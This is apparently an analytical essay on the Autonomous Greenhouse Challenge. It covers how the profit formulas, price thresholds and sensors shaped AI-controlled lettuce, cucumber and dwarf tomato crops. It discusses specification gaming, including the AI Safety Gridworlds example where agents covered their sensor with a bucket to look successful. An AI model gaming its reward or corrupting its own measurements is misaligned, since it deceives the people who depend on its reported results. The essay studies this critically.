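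VeggieMight also left out the lamps and had the lowest plant density of all, but it did not win because tip burn and misshapen heads made much of its crop unsellable. MondayLettuce had a very high density, averaging 36.7 heads per square metre. That would have earned €18.35 if every head had been class A, but the crowded plants got too little light and the team earned €11.83. A formula based only on the number of heads would have rewarded this crowding, but the quality classes prevented that.

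The charge for interventions was large compared with the other prices. Koala paid €1.00 for a single bug fix, after confusing its blackout screen with its energy screen, and only €0.15 for all its heat, electricity and carbon dioxide. Without the charge, DigitalCucumbers would have made €6.39 and overtaken the reference. The organisers wanted to discourage teams from stepping in, and the charge probably did so. But it also gave teams a reason to leave a fault alone if they expected to lose less than €1 per square metre from it, which would be a bad incentive for a measure of autonomy to create on a commercial farm.

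### What price thresholds do

The lettuce prices jump at two points. A head of 249 grams earns €0.40, one of 250 grams earns €0.50, and one of 320 grams also earns €0.50. Extra weight raises the price only when it carries a head over a threshold. A profit-maximising controller will therefore try to bring as many heads as possible just past 250 grams, but no further. Economists call this bunching, and they see it in tax data when many people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins.

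As plants vary, the best average weight is somewhat above the threshold. In this invented example, a computer grades each head separately, and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 grams:

| Average weight | Class A | Class B | Unsellable | Average income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 g | 50% | 43% | 7% | €0.42 |
| 270 g | 84% | 15% | 1% | €0.48 |
| 290 g | 98% | 2% | 0% | €0.50 |

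The first 20 grams above the threshold add about 6 cents per head, and the next 20 add less than 2. The controller should harvest when another day of growth costs more than it adds to the crop's value. A more even crop could be harvested earlier, so the thresholds also reward uniformity, which shops may well want.

The step in the carbon dioxide price applies only to gas used above 12 kilograms, so a thirteenth kilogram costs €0.12 more than it would have at the lower rate. That gives teams much less reason to stop at 12 kilograms than they have to avoid losing a fifth of the price of a lettuce.

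The competitions provide little evidence of bunching. In the first lettuce cycle, most of the algorithms timed the harvest close to 250 grams, but that was also the organisers' target weight. In the second cycle, all five teams overshot it. The cucumber teams could not aim for the 375-gram threshold because greenhouse staff decided when to pick, and did so at about 400 grams. Elings, Righini and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence*, a separate paper with the same title as the one above.

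Bunching becomes specification gaming when the controller gets a product to meet the threshold in a way that makes it worse for the buyer, as with the overwatered lettuce described earlier. The 2022 teams could not have tried this, because staff also controlled the irrigation. Withholding a decision from the controller is a crude protection, but it works even against tricks nobody has thought of.

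### What happens when the last harvest date is known

In 2018 and 2020 the organisers announced the date of the last harvest in advance. After that date, unripe fruit and the plants themselves were worth nothing. It therefore made sense to stop supporting the plants' long-term growth and put everything into the remaining fruit.

The usual way to do this is topping, which removes a plant's growing tip so that it forms no new fruit and can use its sugar for the fruit it already has. The 2018 season ended on 7 December and a cucumber took 17.3 days on average to grow, so as a rough estimate, fruit that started to grow after about 20 November would be too late. Sonoma and iGrow topped their plants on 20 November and The Croperators on the 19th, almost exactly on time. AiCU waited until the 26th, even though fruit grew slowest in its cool greenhouse. The growers topped theirs on 9 November, which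 may have cost them some late cucumbers.

The 2020 teams could also adjust the temperature. AuTomatoes and DIGILOG raised it sharply in the final weeks, probably to ripen the remaining fruit in time for the last harvest on 29 May. DIGILOG topped its plants on 24 April and had no fruit left on them at the end. IUA.CAAS topped on 23 April and kept a steadier temperature, while The Automators waited until 30 April to top. Both were left with unripe tomatoes. The growers' late doubling of stems was also a response to the 29 May deadline.

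None of this is gaming if the season really ends on that date, and commercial growers also top their plants before clearing a greenhouse. It becomes a problem if the deadline exists only in the formula. A controller that learned from these seasons could wear out a crop that its owner wanted to keep until July, because its objective gave the plants no value after May. The short-sighted planners described earlier make a similar mistake every hour. As with those planners, the remedy is to add a value to the objective, in this case for the state of the crop on the last day.

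### Did AI beat the growers?

After the 2020 competition, the juror Leo Marcelis said that "the use of knowledge and AI can now outcompete the grower", according to HortiDaily's *AI growing team outperforms human growers in autonomous growing challenge*. The organisers have since been more careful, with Maree and colleagues writing that intelligent algorithms can outperform experienced growers in experimental greenhouse trials.

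Only the 2018 and 2020 competitions compared the AI teams with human growers. In 2018 the five AI teams made an average profit of €16.89, 20% less than the growers. In 2020 the AI teams averaged €4.65, 50% more than the growers. The AI teams clearly improved relative to the growers, though the crop and the rules also changed. In 2022 the reference compartment ran on an algorithm by the university's own researchers, and it would have come second.

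Luck could explain a good deal of this, because nobody ran the same strategy in two compartments to measure the effect of chance. The rules for 2022, in Wageningen University & Research's *3rd International Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (2021), assigned the compartments at random, which is fair to the teams but does not show how large that effect was. If all six compartments had been equally well run and luck alone had decided the ranking, at least one team would have beaten the growers five times out of six. The growers would have come last one time in six. The chance of both results together is 14%, too high to rule out luck on the rankings alone. In 2020, the profits of the bottom four compartments were within €0.49 of one another, so their order means very little, but the top two were well ahead.

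The comparison also had people on both sides. The teams included horticultural experts, Sonoma relied on a hand-written policy, and in 2020 every team still had humans involved in its decisions. The growers, meanwhile, had to stop visiting their greenhouse halfway through the 2020 competition because of the COVID-19 outbreak. They worked from video, telephone calls and data during what Stijger called the most critical period. He said he would not have taken part if the organisers had asked him to grow entirely at a distance. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence of how the algorithms would compare with growers who can walk through their crop.

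The growers may also have been pursuing different goals. Hemming and colleagues describe avoiding aborted fruit as an important aim for cucumber growers, and the 2018 growers did this better than any team. They used little lamplight early on because they believed it would prepare the plants for autumn. Growers may also keep fewer fruits on the plant than would be best in good weather, so that they lose less if the weather turns dull. That caution helps a business that has to survive many seasons, but it helps much less in a competition with one season and one winner, where coming last is no worse than coming third.

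The organisers used models to address some of these doubts. Elings and colleagues simulated each 2018 compartment and then swapped in the other teams' strategies one at a time. The growers would have harvested substantially more with Sonoma's lighting, and 10% more with AiCU's crop management, mainly because its stems were more closely spaced. AiCU's use of carbon dioxide would have added only 1%. Because the simulated greenhouses are identical, these differences cannot come from one compartment being better than another, so the growers' lower yield was at least partly the result of their decisions.

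This is reasonable evidence, but the model's errors are nearly as large as some of the differences it is meant to explain. It predicted a yield of 34.5 kilograms per square metre for the growers, close to their actual 34.6, but overestimated the yields of the four teams in the analysis by 5% to 8%. It also put iGrow ahead of the growers, when iGrow actually finished slightly behind. The model doesn't include disease, so its results leave out any benefit from caution about damp air or overcrowding. Elings and colleagues also changed only one strategy at a time, so they did not test how the changes would work together.

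The analysis is more convincing about why Sonoma won than about whether AI was necessary. Sonoma's advantage came largely from more lamplight and a denser crop, and a person can choose both. Hemming and colleagues write that growers can apply the lessons of the 2018 competition directly, even without AI.

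## Did the winner of the 2024 competition exploit its objective?

Garden centres sell dwarf tomatoes as ornamental pot plants, so a good-looking plant is worth more. The organisers of the 2024 competition could not measure appearance, so they paid for ripe fruit instead. Team IDEAS, six researchers from Zhejiang University in China, won by a wide margin with a crop so crowded that its plants grew into one another. Of the four editions, this one came closest to specification gaming. The organisers wanted more than one thing from the crop, and whether the win counts as gaming depends on what those things were.

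### Pot plants or food?

The rules in Wageningen University & Research's *4th International Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (2024) set the goal of growing a crop fully autonomously "with high sustainability and profit", but do not specify a buyer.

Monique Bijlaard, a researcher at Wageningen University & Research, said in the university's *4th edition of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge is now really underway* (2024) that consumers mostly bought dwarf tomatoes at garden centres. She hoped that urban farms would one day use them to help feed very large cities. Ordinary greenhouse tomatoes are hard to fit into such farms because they are tall vines that growers train up wires.

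Maree and colleagues also describe both uses. They note that paying for fruit suits a possible second market, where dwarf plants would be an efficient, fully automated source of cherry tomatoes.

These markets need different plants. A pot plant has to stand up by itself and look healthy, and some of its fruit can ripen after the customer takes it home. A plant that goes straight to a picking robot doesn't need to look good, as long as the robot can reach the fruit.

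### The objective, term by term

The score was the average net profit per square metre per day:

net profit = (price of a pot − €0.75 − running costs per pot) × average density ÷ days from transplanting to harvest.

The average density comes from the average floor area per pot, as in the lettuce competition. Dividing by the number of days was new, and it fixed the lettuce formula's weak penalty for delay. (The formula that Maree and colleagues print stops short of this last division, but their unit and their results require it.)

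| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Price of a pot | Nothing if less than 33% of the fruit is red. Otherwise it rises with the weight of ripe fruit up to 150 g, then stays at €1.80 |
| Young plant | €0.75 per pot, for seed, pot, soil and raising the plant |
| Basic equipment | €18.125 per m² per year |
| Lamps | €0.07 per year for each µmol/m²/s of installed capacity |
| Spacing | €1.50 per m² per year for each step |
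| Electricity, heat and carbon dioxide | The 2024 prices given earlier |

A pot also needed at least 50 grams of ripe fruit, and fruit with more dry matter earned a small premium. Maree and colleagues define "gains" as the price minus the €0.75 cost of the young plant. A pot that reached the 150-gram ceiling without the premium had gains of €1.05.

Every crop started at 56 pots per square metre. The algorithms could thin it to 42, then 30, then 20, and they could skip steps or never move the pots. Over a 70-day crop, one step cost only €0.29 per square metre, which is less than a cent per pot at the winner's density. Giving plants more room was expensive because it raised the cost of floor space, heat and light per pot.

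### The results

All six compartments made a profit, according to figures from Maree and colleagues, whose own algorithm ran the reference compartment. The costs include only running costs because the gains are already net of the price of the young plant.

| Compartment | Ripe fruit (g/pot) | Gains (€/pot) | Costs (€/pot) | Days | Average pots per m² | Net profit (€/m² per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
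| IDEAS | 219 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 70 | 39.7 | 0.34 |
| MuGrow | 252 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 70 | 33.1 | 0.18 |
| Trigger | 268 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 80 | 33.4 | 0.13 |
| Reference | 275 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 74 | 25.3 | 0.13 |
| AgriFusion | 258 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 78 | 25.0 | 0.12 |
| Tomatonuts | 283 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 80 | 23.0 | 0.04 |

For IDEAS, the formula gives (1.05 − 0.44) × 39.7 ÷ 70 = €0.346 per square metre per day. The table has 0.34, probably because the other columns are rounded.

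IDEAS had by far the lowest cost per pot because it spread similar running costs over many more pots than the reference. Its running costs for the whole crop were €17.47 per square metre (€0.44 per pot × 39.7 pots per square metre), compared with €16.95 for the reference.

### Why the official order is different

IDEAS also won the competition, but the teams behind it did not finish in order of net profit. HortiDaily's *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* puts AgriFusion second, Trigger fourth and Tomatonuts fifth, which leaves MuGrow third. On net profit alone, MuGrow would have been second, Trigger third and AgriFusion fourth among the five teams. Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) attributes the difference to bonus and penalty points.

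Each intervention by a team reduced its gains by €0.10 per pot. Maree and colleagues left this penalty out of their table to judge profit and autonomy separately. Trigger intervened twice, once over irrigation and once over the harvest date. If both interventions counted, its score fell to (1.05 − 0.73 − 0.20) × 33.4 ÷ 80 = €0.05, below AgriFusion's €0.12.

That explains how AgriFusion passed Trigger, but not how it passed MuGrow, which had made 50% more profit and has no recorded intervention. The difference must have come from the bonus points for pest control. These points were worth 25% of the final score under the March rules, but 20% according to Wageningen University & Research's *Biological crop protection in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (2024).

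The bonus also used a proxy. Each week Denise Huyskes, a pest control adviser at the university, inspected the plants for whitefly and entered the counts in an app. The teams then recommended how many parasitic wasps or predatory bugs to use, and they earned points if their advice matched hers. The score therefore measured agreement with an expert and did not include the number of surviving whiteflies. The teams did badly at first but later often earned full marks, which Huyskes thinks was mainly because they had seen the expert advice from earlier weeks. Imitating a good adviser is a sensible way for beginners to start, but imitation would have earned full marks even if the adviser had been wrong.

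### How much of the win came from density?

One way to check is to recalculate IDEAS's result at the reference's density of 25.3 pots per square metre, with nothing else changed. Gains of €1.05 per pot then come to €26.57 per square metre. Subtracting the same running costs of €17.47 leaves €9.10, or €0.13 per square metre per day over 70 days, the same as the reference.

The calculation assumes that plants with more space would have earned no more per pot. That is fairly safe here, because IDEAS's pots were already well above 150 grams and extra fruit would not have raised the price, though drier fruit might have earned a few cents more. The reverse calculation gives a similar answer. With 39.7 pots per square metre, the reference would have made €0.33, provided each pot still had at least 150 grams of ripe fruit.

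Density explains less of the gap between IDEAS and MuGrow. At MuGrow's 33.1 pots per square metre, IDEAS would have made €0.25, still well above MuGrow's €0.18. The rest of the gap comes from running costs, which were about €0.35 per square metre per day for MuGrow and €0.25 for IDEAS. MuGrow's crop received 50% more light than IDEAS's, and most of the extra light came from lamps. HortiDaily reports that MuGrow had put limits on its lighting algorithm because the team did not fully trust it, and that these limits kept the lamps on when other signals showed that the crop did not need them. IDEAS saved energy by using its screens extensively.

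Stef Maree, the data scientist who led the analysis, said density was the winning factor and was almost twice as high in IDEAS's compartment as in most others. Averaged over the whole crop, it was between 19% and 73% higher. Maree was right that density was important, but IDEAS would probably have won even without the highest density in the competition, as long as its density stayed above the reference's.

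### Why the price ceiling favours crowding

Running costs hardly depend on the number of pots. In IDEAS's compartment, the gains from the first 17 pots per square metre covered these costs, and each further pot added €1.05 of profit. IDEAS had 23 of these profitable pots per square metre, compared with 9 for the reference.

Crowding normally reduces the income from each plant, because plants that compete for light produce less fruit. Under the ceiling, fruit beyond 150 grams per pot earned nothing, so a pot above that weight could lose the excess without losing income. The reference's pots carried 275 grams of ripe fruit on average, 125 grams more than the ceiling. Moving the plants closer together reduces this excess and makes room for more pots, whose fruit earns money up to the ceiling.

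Trigger grew more fruit per square metre than IDEAS did in its one crop, producing 9.0 kilograms to IDEAS's 8.7 with fewer pots and ten more days. But Trigger had only 33.4 pots to sell from each square metre, and its heavier plants sold for the same price.

A different price rule would have made the contest much closer. Suppose the price had kept rising in proportion to ripe weight, at a rate that gives IDEAS's 219-gram pots the same €1.80. Ignoring the dry-matter premium, the scores would have been:

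| Compartment | With the ceiling | Price proportional to weight |
|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Trigger | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Reference | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| MuGrow | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The teams would have grown their crops differently under such a rule, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that the ceiling accounted for most of IDEAS's margin but did not decide who came first.

The formula could also have rewarded more crowding than IDEAS tried. Its 8.7 kilograms of fruit, spread over 56 pots, would have averaged 155 grams per pot, still above the ceiling. If the total harvest had held up, a controller that never moved its pots would have made about €0.59 per square metre per day. IDEAS gave its plants more room than that, so either it did not expect the harvest to hold up or it missed a large profit.

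The ceiling is reasonable for pot plants, since shoppers choose a plant and do not pay by the gram, but strange for a farm that sells tomatoes by weight. The organisers took the ceiling from the pot plant market but, as in the tomato market, gave no credit for appearance. Crowding is most profitable when a formula combines the two.

### What the score left out

Growers usually move potted plants apart when the leaves begin to overlap, because a stretched plant with a thin stem and a heavy load of fruit falls over easily.

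IDEAS kept its crop dense until very late. Greenhouse staff moved the pots apart on 20 October, 47 days after transplanting, and found it difficult because the plants were so intertwined. The canopy ended up slightly taller than in the other compartments, with a slightly lower fruit count and more fruits under 6 grams. Maree and colleagues also report that high density caused yellow lower leaves and thin, unstable stems, which they say might matter on a commercial farm. These side effects mattered little in the trial because they "were not part of the cultivation objective".

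Some of this happened in other compartments too. Several compartments had yellow leaves, and plants in every compartment except IDEAS's became top-heavy and sagged. IDEAS's plants stayed up because they leaned on one another, which would not help a customer who buys only one. Bijlaard said of the plants in general that "they were not all equally beautiful". HortiDaily's reporter agreed that the crop no longer looked attractive by harvest, and added that this had not been the goal.

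The score also left out most of the labour. It included the same charge for a spacing step whether the plants were separate or staff had to untangle them. It included no charge for harvesting or transport, although unstable plants make both harder.

These omissions could have changed the result even at a modest cost. IDEAS would have lost its lead over MuGrow if its pots had sold for €0.30 less each because of their looks, if handling had cost an extra €0.30 per pot, or if shops had rejected one pot in six. However, nobody recorded how many of the plants a garden centre would have accepted, and the other teams' plants might have lost value as well.

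The dwarf tomato formula set minimums for ripeness and weight, but it had no equivalent of the quality classes that made crowding plants unprofitable in the lettuce competition.

Pests were another risk that the objective didn't account for. AgriFusion planted only 25 pots per square metre because it feared an outbreak. Its captain later said the team would have planted more densely if it had known how well the pest control would work. At IDEAS's density and its own running costs, AgriFusion would have made about €0.32 instead of €0.12. But one autumn without a serious outbreak is weak evidence that dense crops are safe, and AgriFusion's caution might have protected its profit in another year.

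### Should growers plant more densely?

Maree concluded from the result that growers may have more room than they think to "let go of their standards", for example when electricity is expensive. Spacing keeps a plant in good shape and lets light reach all its leaves, but Maree said it had turned out to be unnecessary for a good yield.

Independent evidence for part of this was published in April 2024, five months before the competition's crop began, so the teams could have read it. In *Dynamic plant spacing in tomato results in high yields*, Karpe, Marcelis and Heuvelink (2024) grew another dwarf variety from the same breeder for 100 days in a climate-controlled room. (Leo Marcelis was also on the competition's jury.) In two treatments the plants stayed at a constant density. In the other two they started at the highest density, and the researchers moved them apart whenever leaves covered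 more than 90% or 75% of the floor.

| Treatment | Average plants per m² | Ripe fruit (kg/m²) | Weight per fruit (g) | Stem diameter (mm) | Sugar (°Brix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dense | 100 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 90% leaf cover | 54 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| 75% leaf cover | 41 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Always sparse | 19 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

The constantly dense crop gave the most fruit, but its fruits were smaller and less sweet, and each plant lost about five leaves. Moving the plants apart in steps gave more than twice the yield of the sparse crop with almost no loss of fruit quality. The sparse density was based on the breeder's advice for final spacing, so a grower who used it from the first day would have wasted a lot of light.

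IDEAS averaged 39.7 pots per square metre, close to the 41 in Karpe and colleagues' gentlest spacing treatment, but it kept its plants tightly packed for much longer. Karpe and colleagues first moved their plants on day 21 and had moved them three more times by day 49. The averages don't show this difference, and the only term in the competition's score that reflected it was the small charge per step, which slightly favoured moving the pots less often.

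The experiment is also a poor guide to how the plants would look in a shop, because Karpe and colleagues supported each plant with a wooden stick and removed its side shoots twice a week. That is a lot of work for a crop that appeals mainly because it needs little handling. Their results support denser planting for fruit when combined with timely spacing, but not leaving the plants to tangle.

Later research has not settled the question. A report in Food Online (2026) describes trials comparing varieties and light levels. Very compact varieties such as "Twiggy" and "Red Velvet" yielded well per unit of area, and brighter light made the plants produce more fruit and ripen it sooner. The trials did not repeat IDEAS's strategy. *Effects of leaf removal on photosynthetic activity, fruit yield, and quality*, a preprint on even smaller tomato plants, calls the best way to manage their canopy "poorly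 defined".

### The figure of 45 kilograms a year

The strongest claim for the dense crop is that it would produce 45 kilograms of tomatoes per square metre per year. Maree and colleagues compare this with 30 kilograms for ordinary cherry tomatoes on high wires in greenhouses with lamps. The 45 kilograms comes from multiplying 8.7 kilograms per crop (219 grams × 39.7 pots) by 5.2 crops per year (365 ÷ 70).

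The figure of 5.2 crops a year is extrapolated from the one crop IDEAS grew, between early September and mid-November, and the fruit weight comes from 50 plants in the middle of the compartment. A winter crop would get less sunlight and need more lamplight and heating to produce the same harvest. A summer crop would get more sunlight but might suffer from heat. The calculation also leaves no time between crops. If cleaning and replanting took a week, the yearly total would fall to about 41 kilograms.

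The two figures may also count area differently. Each growing table measured 9.9 square metres and held 200 pots, or about 20 pots per square metre, the widest spacing available. The densities therefore seem to refer to the area of the tables. A farm also needs floor space for paths or machinery, and if this took up 10% of the greenhouse (an invented figure), the total would fall to about 37 kilograms. That is still more than 30, so the claim that dwarf tomatoes can outproduce vines is plausible. Testing it properly would require a full year of consecutive crops.

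Karpe and colleagues made a similar calculation for their densest treatment and got 40.5 kilograms. Multiplying is safer here because a windowless climate room has no seasons, but that treatment also produced the worst fruit.

A high yield does not make the crop profitable as food. The 2020 competition valued cherry tomatoes at about €2.50 per kilogram. At that price, the 219 grams of tomatoes on one IDEAS plant would sell for €0.55, less than the €0.75 cost of the young plant. Even Tomatonuts, which had the heaviest plants in the trial, would not have covered the cost of its pots. Market prices change, but IDEAS would have needed €5.43 per kilogram to break even on all the listed costs.

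By this measure the reference did slightly better, breaking even at €5.16. For each kilogram of ripe fruit, IDEAS spent €2.01 on running costs and used 4.6 plants, while the reference spent €2.44 and used 3.6 plants. If young plants cost less than about €0.46 each, IDEAS's dense crop would be the cheaper way to grow tomatoes. At the competition's prices, the dense crop was the better strategy only because buyers paid €1.80 for a pot, which is what someone might pay for an attractive plant.

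### Was it gaming?

The case for calling it gaming is that a nursery that gave this formula to a controller would intend to sell pot plants, but could end up with a greenhouse full of stretched plants that fall over when a customer at the garden centre separates them. The profit calculated by the formula would still be the best of the season.

On the other hand, IDEAS broke no rules and fooled no sensors. The organisers let teams choose the density, and staff picked and weighed the fruit by hand. The organisers had themselves described fruit weight as a substitute for looks and decided to accept it, saying that it suited another use they cared about. By contrast, in the usual examples of gaming, such as the robot arm that flipped a Lego block over, the designer discovers the gap between the measure and the goal only when the system exploits it.

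It is also unclear how much of the strategy came from an AI system. The teams did not have to disclose their code, and Maree and colleagues do not analyse how the algorithms worked. IDEAS's software may have found the dense strategy by searching in the university's simulator, where plant density was one of the decisions. Alternatively, the team may have read the price rules, seen the ceiling and told the software to keep the pots together. The qualifying-round scores in Wageningen University & Research's *International Challenge* are compatible with either explanation. IDEAS came first overall and did very well at controlling the simulated greenhouse, but it got the lowest mark of the five finalists for its strategy and AI approach. If people chose the density, the price formula influenced them in the same way as it would have influenced software.

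On balance, IDEAS optimised the stated goal well, and the fault lay in the goal, which left out a pot plant's looks. IDEAS's large margin of victory is poor evidence that growers are wrong about spacing, because much of that margin came from a price ceiling that made fruit above 150 grams worthless.

The objective could have been partly repaired without new technology. Staff handled 50 plants from each compartment at harvest, and a few experienced growers could have sorted them into saleable and unsaleable before anyone picked the fruit. The growers would sometimes have disagreed, and the controllers would still have had no access to the grades while the crop was growing, but a score that included the grades would at least have rewarded caution. The public dataset described in *4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes photographs of every canopy, so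 growers could still grade the crops. However, the photographs show the plants from above, which hides the thin stems and most of the yellow leaves.

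## What goes wrong when a controller relies on sensors to judge the crop?

A controller gets all its information about the plants from cameras, scales and other sensors. A toy problem about watering tomatoes shows how badly things can go wrong when the sensor readings also determine the controller's score.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of small computer worlds for testing learning algorithms. In one, an agent (the program that chooses the actions) moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. One square holds a bucket, which the agent puts over its head if it steps there. Every plant then looks watered, although the plants keep drying out.

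Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, which counted the plants that were actually watered. They trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps per run. Both learned to use the bucket, so they earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score.

Sensor exploitation is a form of specification gaming in which the controller raises its score by making a measurement wrong, keeping it wrong, or improving only the spot where the sensor measures. Leike and colleagues give the example of a bucket that makes every tomato look watered to the agent. They point out that the agent has no obvious way to tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a switch that turns on a sprinkler.

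Ordinary measurement error lowers a controller's score, so the controller has an incentive to overcome it, but it has no such incentive when an error raises the score. For any sensor failure in a greenhouse, it is therefore useful to check whether the failure raised or lowered the controller's score. The failures that the competition papers describe appear to have lowered it.

### A scale that stopped the water

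In 2024, team Trigger used a weighing scale to decide when to water its dwarf tomatoes. A pot gets lighter as the plant uses water, so its weight is a reasonable guide to when the plant needs more. The right number of pots on the scale depended on plant spacing, and greenhouse staff had instructions for each spacing. According to Maree and colleagues, this arrangement still caused the algorithm to wrongly stop all irrigation.

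They do not give the pot counts, but an invented example shows how such a mistake could happen. Suppose a wet pot weighs 600 grams and a dry one 400, and there are six pots on the scale. After a spacing step, the algorithm uses a count of four, but all six pots are still there. When they are dry, the scale correctly reads 2,400 grams. The algorithm divides this by four to get 600 grams per pot, the weight of a wet pot, so it gives the plants no water.

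Plant growth can cause the same error more slowly. By harvest, Trigger's plants carried an average of 268 grams of ripe fruit, the weight of 13 shots of irrigation water. An algorithm that does not subtract the plant's growing weight will classify a heavy, dry pot as wet.

The stoppage threatened Trigger's whole crop, so this was a measurement problem, not gaming. A second source of information might have exposed it. Each compartment had moisture sensors in three pots, and the equipment recorded how much water drained from the tables. Leike and colleagues describe theoretical work on the same remedy, in which an agent with several sources of information about its reward can detect and discard corrupted observations.

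Adding sensors does not necessarily help. In the 2018 cucumber competition, Hemming and colleagues found no link between a team's results and the number or type of its extra sensors. The Croperators installed the most, including a weighing gutter and sap flow meters, and came fourth of six compartments in net profit. Sonoma won, and its algorithm used only one extra sensor, which measured leaf wetness. The team had also installed eight cameras but did not use their images. This is weak evidence against sensors, because staff still measured the crop by hand and shared the results with every team.

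The 2024 teams had similar difficulties. They told the organisers that a camera measuring chlorophyll fluorescence, a faint glow from leaves that can indicate stress, gave valuable insights. But it was not always clear how an algorithm should respond to a stressed plant. The teams also did not know how reliable some of the sensors were, another reason to leave them out of the control loop.

### Ripe fruit under the leaves

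The most expensive measurement problem in 2024 was judging when the tomatoes were ripe. A camera took hourly photographs from about 1.5 metres directly above the crop, so leaves and upper fruit hid most of the lower trusses. The project leader, Silke Hemming, told HortiDaily that a plant's weight does not show how much of its fruit is ripe either.

Trigger had trouble even with the fruit its camera could see. The team said its computer vision algorithm did not work properly because of colour differences in the reds of the images, and set the harvest date by hand.

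All six crops were harvested 5 to 11 days after net profit would have peaked. Maree and colleagues worked this out afterwards from measurements that the algorithms never received. On three dates, about two weeks apart, staff had picked and weighed the fruit of six plants in each compartment. The researchers drew straight lines between these results and the final harvest to estimate the most profitable harvest date. Harvesting on that date would have earned IDEAS another €0.06 per square metre per day (17%) and MuGrow another €0.09 (50%), and IDEAS would still have won.

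The exact number of days is uncertain because six plants are a small sample and fruit does not ripen at a constant rate. But even if the estimate is off by a day or two, every crop was late.

Some of the delay may have been deliberate, because a pot with less than 33% red fruit was worth nothing, while one that had been ripe for a week still sold at the full price. By a rough calculation from IDEAS's figures, each extra day cost about 0.6 cents per pot in heat, light and other running costs, plus 0.9 cents in delayed profit from the next crop. Harvesting too early could lose the whole €1.80, so waiting another day was worthwhile if it cut the chance of an unsellable crop by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

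Under these rules, a controller with poor data on the fruit should wait longer, so late harvests could be a sensible response to bad information. But the margins were wide, with every crop more than 75% red and even the lightest carrying 219 grams of ripe fruit per pot, well above the price ceiling. Better information would have allowed an earlier harvest at no greater risk. For IDEAS, knowing the best date would have been worth about €4 per square metre over the crop.

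Waiting probably also wasted fruit. In most compartments, plants carried less fruit by weight at harvest than at the last sampling, and staff saw that some fruit had fallen off. Because of the price ceiling, this loss did not reduce anyone's score.

IDEAS's winning strategy made the measurement problem worse. The objective favoured crowded plants, which hide more of their lower fruit from an overhead camera. IDEAS gained nothing from the poor view, so this was not sensor exploitation. But a designer who chose the sensors before the prices could easily miss that the objective would make the fruit harder to see.

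### Lettuces that gained weight but not size

The five teams growing lettuce in 2022 harvested their second crop 5 to 9 days after it reached the 250-gram target, even though their task seemed easier because the price depended on weight and the whole head was visible above ground.

Petropoulou and colleagues later tested how well camera images could have predicted the weight. Their cameras hung 1 metre above the crop and took a picture every 15 minutes. A neural network marked which pixels were lettuce, and the depth data gave the leaf height at each one. The researchers multiplied height by area at each pixel, added up the results to get a volume, and divided it among the plants.

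On test images, the network's outline of the crop overlapped almost perfectly with one drawn by hand, and the estimated heights closely matched measurements with a ruler or similar tool. But the volume was still a poor guide to weight, for two reasons.

Lettuces become denser as they mature. After the last spacing step, around 5 June, the height and volume measured from the images levelled off while the heads kept getting heavier. Petropoulou and colleagues concluded that the late growth came from the centre of the head, which made it more compact. A controller that used volume to track growth would have wrongly calculated that the crop had almost stopped growing.

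Volume estimates from images also miss overlapping leaves. When the heads weighed about 250 grams, the estimate was 6,705 cubic centimetres per head for CVA, which had 15 heads per square metre, and 4,844 for MondayLettuce, which had 22.5. The crowded lettuces looked 28% smaller at the same weight. A controller that waited for 6,000 cubic centimetres could have harvested MondayLettuce's crop long after it was ready.

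Petropoulou and colleagues got a better estimate by multiplying leaf area per plant by maximum height. They fitted a curve to the product and took 7,840 cubic centimetres to mean that a head had reached 250 grams. The table compares the dates in June 2022.

| Compartment | Heads reached 250 g | Image indicator reached its target | Actual harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeggieMight | 4 June | 3 June | 13 June |
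| CVA | 7 June | 3 June | 13 June |
| DigitalCucumbers | 7 June | 7 June | 15 June |
| Reference | 8 June | 5 June | 9 June |
| Koala | 9 June | 3 June | 17 June |
| MondayLettuce | 9 June | Not reached | 14 June |

The new indicator would have replaced late harvests with early ones. Its harvest date would have been right for DigitalCucumbers, nearly right for VeggieMight, and six days too early for Koala. Harvesting early lost money because underweight heads sold for less or not at all. The indicator's average error was 23 grams, and the two price thresholds were only 30 grams apart. The researchers also fitted the curve to lettuces from the same trial, so it might do worse on a new crop.

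The paper does not describe how the teams' algorithms estimated weight, so these faults may not be why the teams harvested late. The profit formula also penalized delay only slightly. No one can calculate how much an earlier harvest would have earned, because there is no record of how many heads were free of defects a week before.

### Where the measurement takes place

Each 2024 compartment had one measuring box for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, placed beside the middle table at crop height. A light sensor stood on that table at a fixed height of half a metre, and the camera pointed down at the middle of the table.

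A sensor reading can be accurate at the sensor's location but wrong for much of the crop. At the 2024 prize-giving, Ghent University researcher Kathy Steppe said that sensors in a tower-shaped growing system in Roeselare, Belgium, had shown differences of up to 4 °C between the top and bottom layers on a summer day, HortiDaily reports. Warmth brings the harvest forward, so a controller with one thermometer in such a tower could misjudge the harvest date for most of the layers.

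Hemming and colleagues report that some of the 2020 teams guarded against this by placing extra climate sensors at several heights. AuTomatoes also measured light at three levels among the leaves and used the results to decide how many leaves to remove.

The choice of plants for the final valuation matters even more, because it decides the score. In 2024, staff picked the fruit of 50 plants from the centre of the middle table, leaving out the side rows. Each compartment started with 600 plants, so the other 550 had almost no influence on the price. In 2022, the camera hung directly over the lettuces that staff would evaluate. Both choices make sense for a fair comparison, since growing conditions differ between the edge and the middle of a table. But they also make gaming possible, because a controller that could give the evaluated plants better conditions would gain by neglecting the rest.

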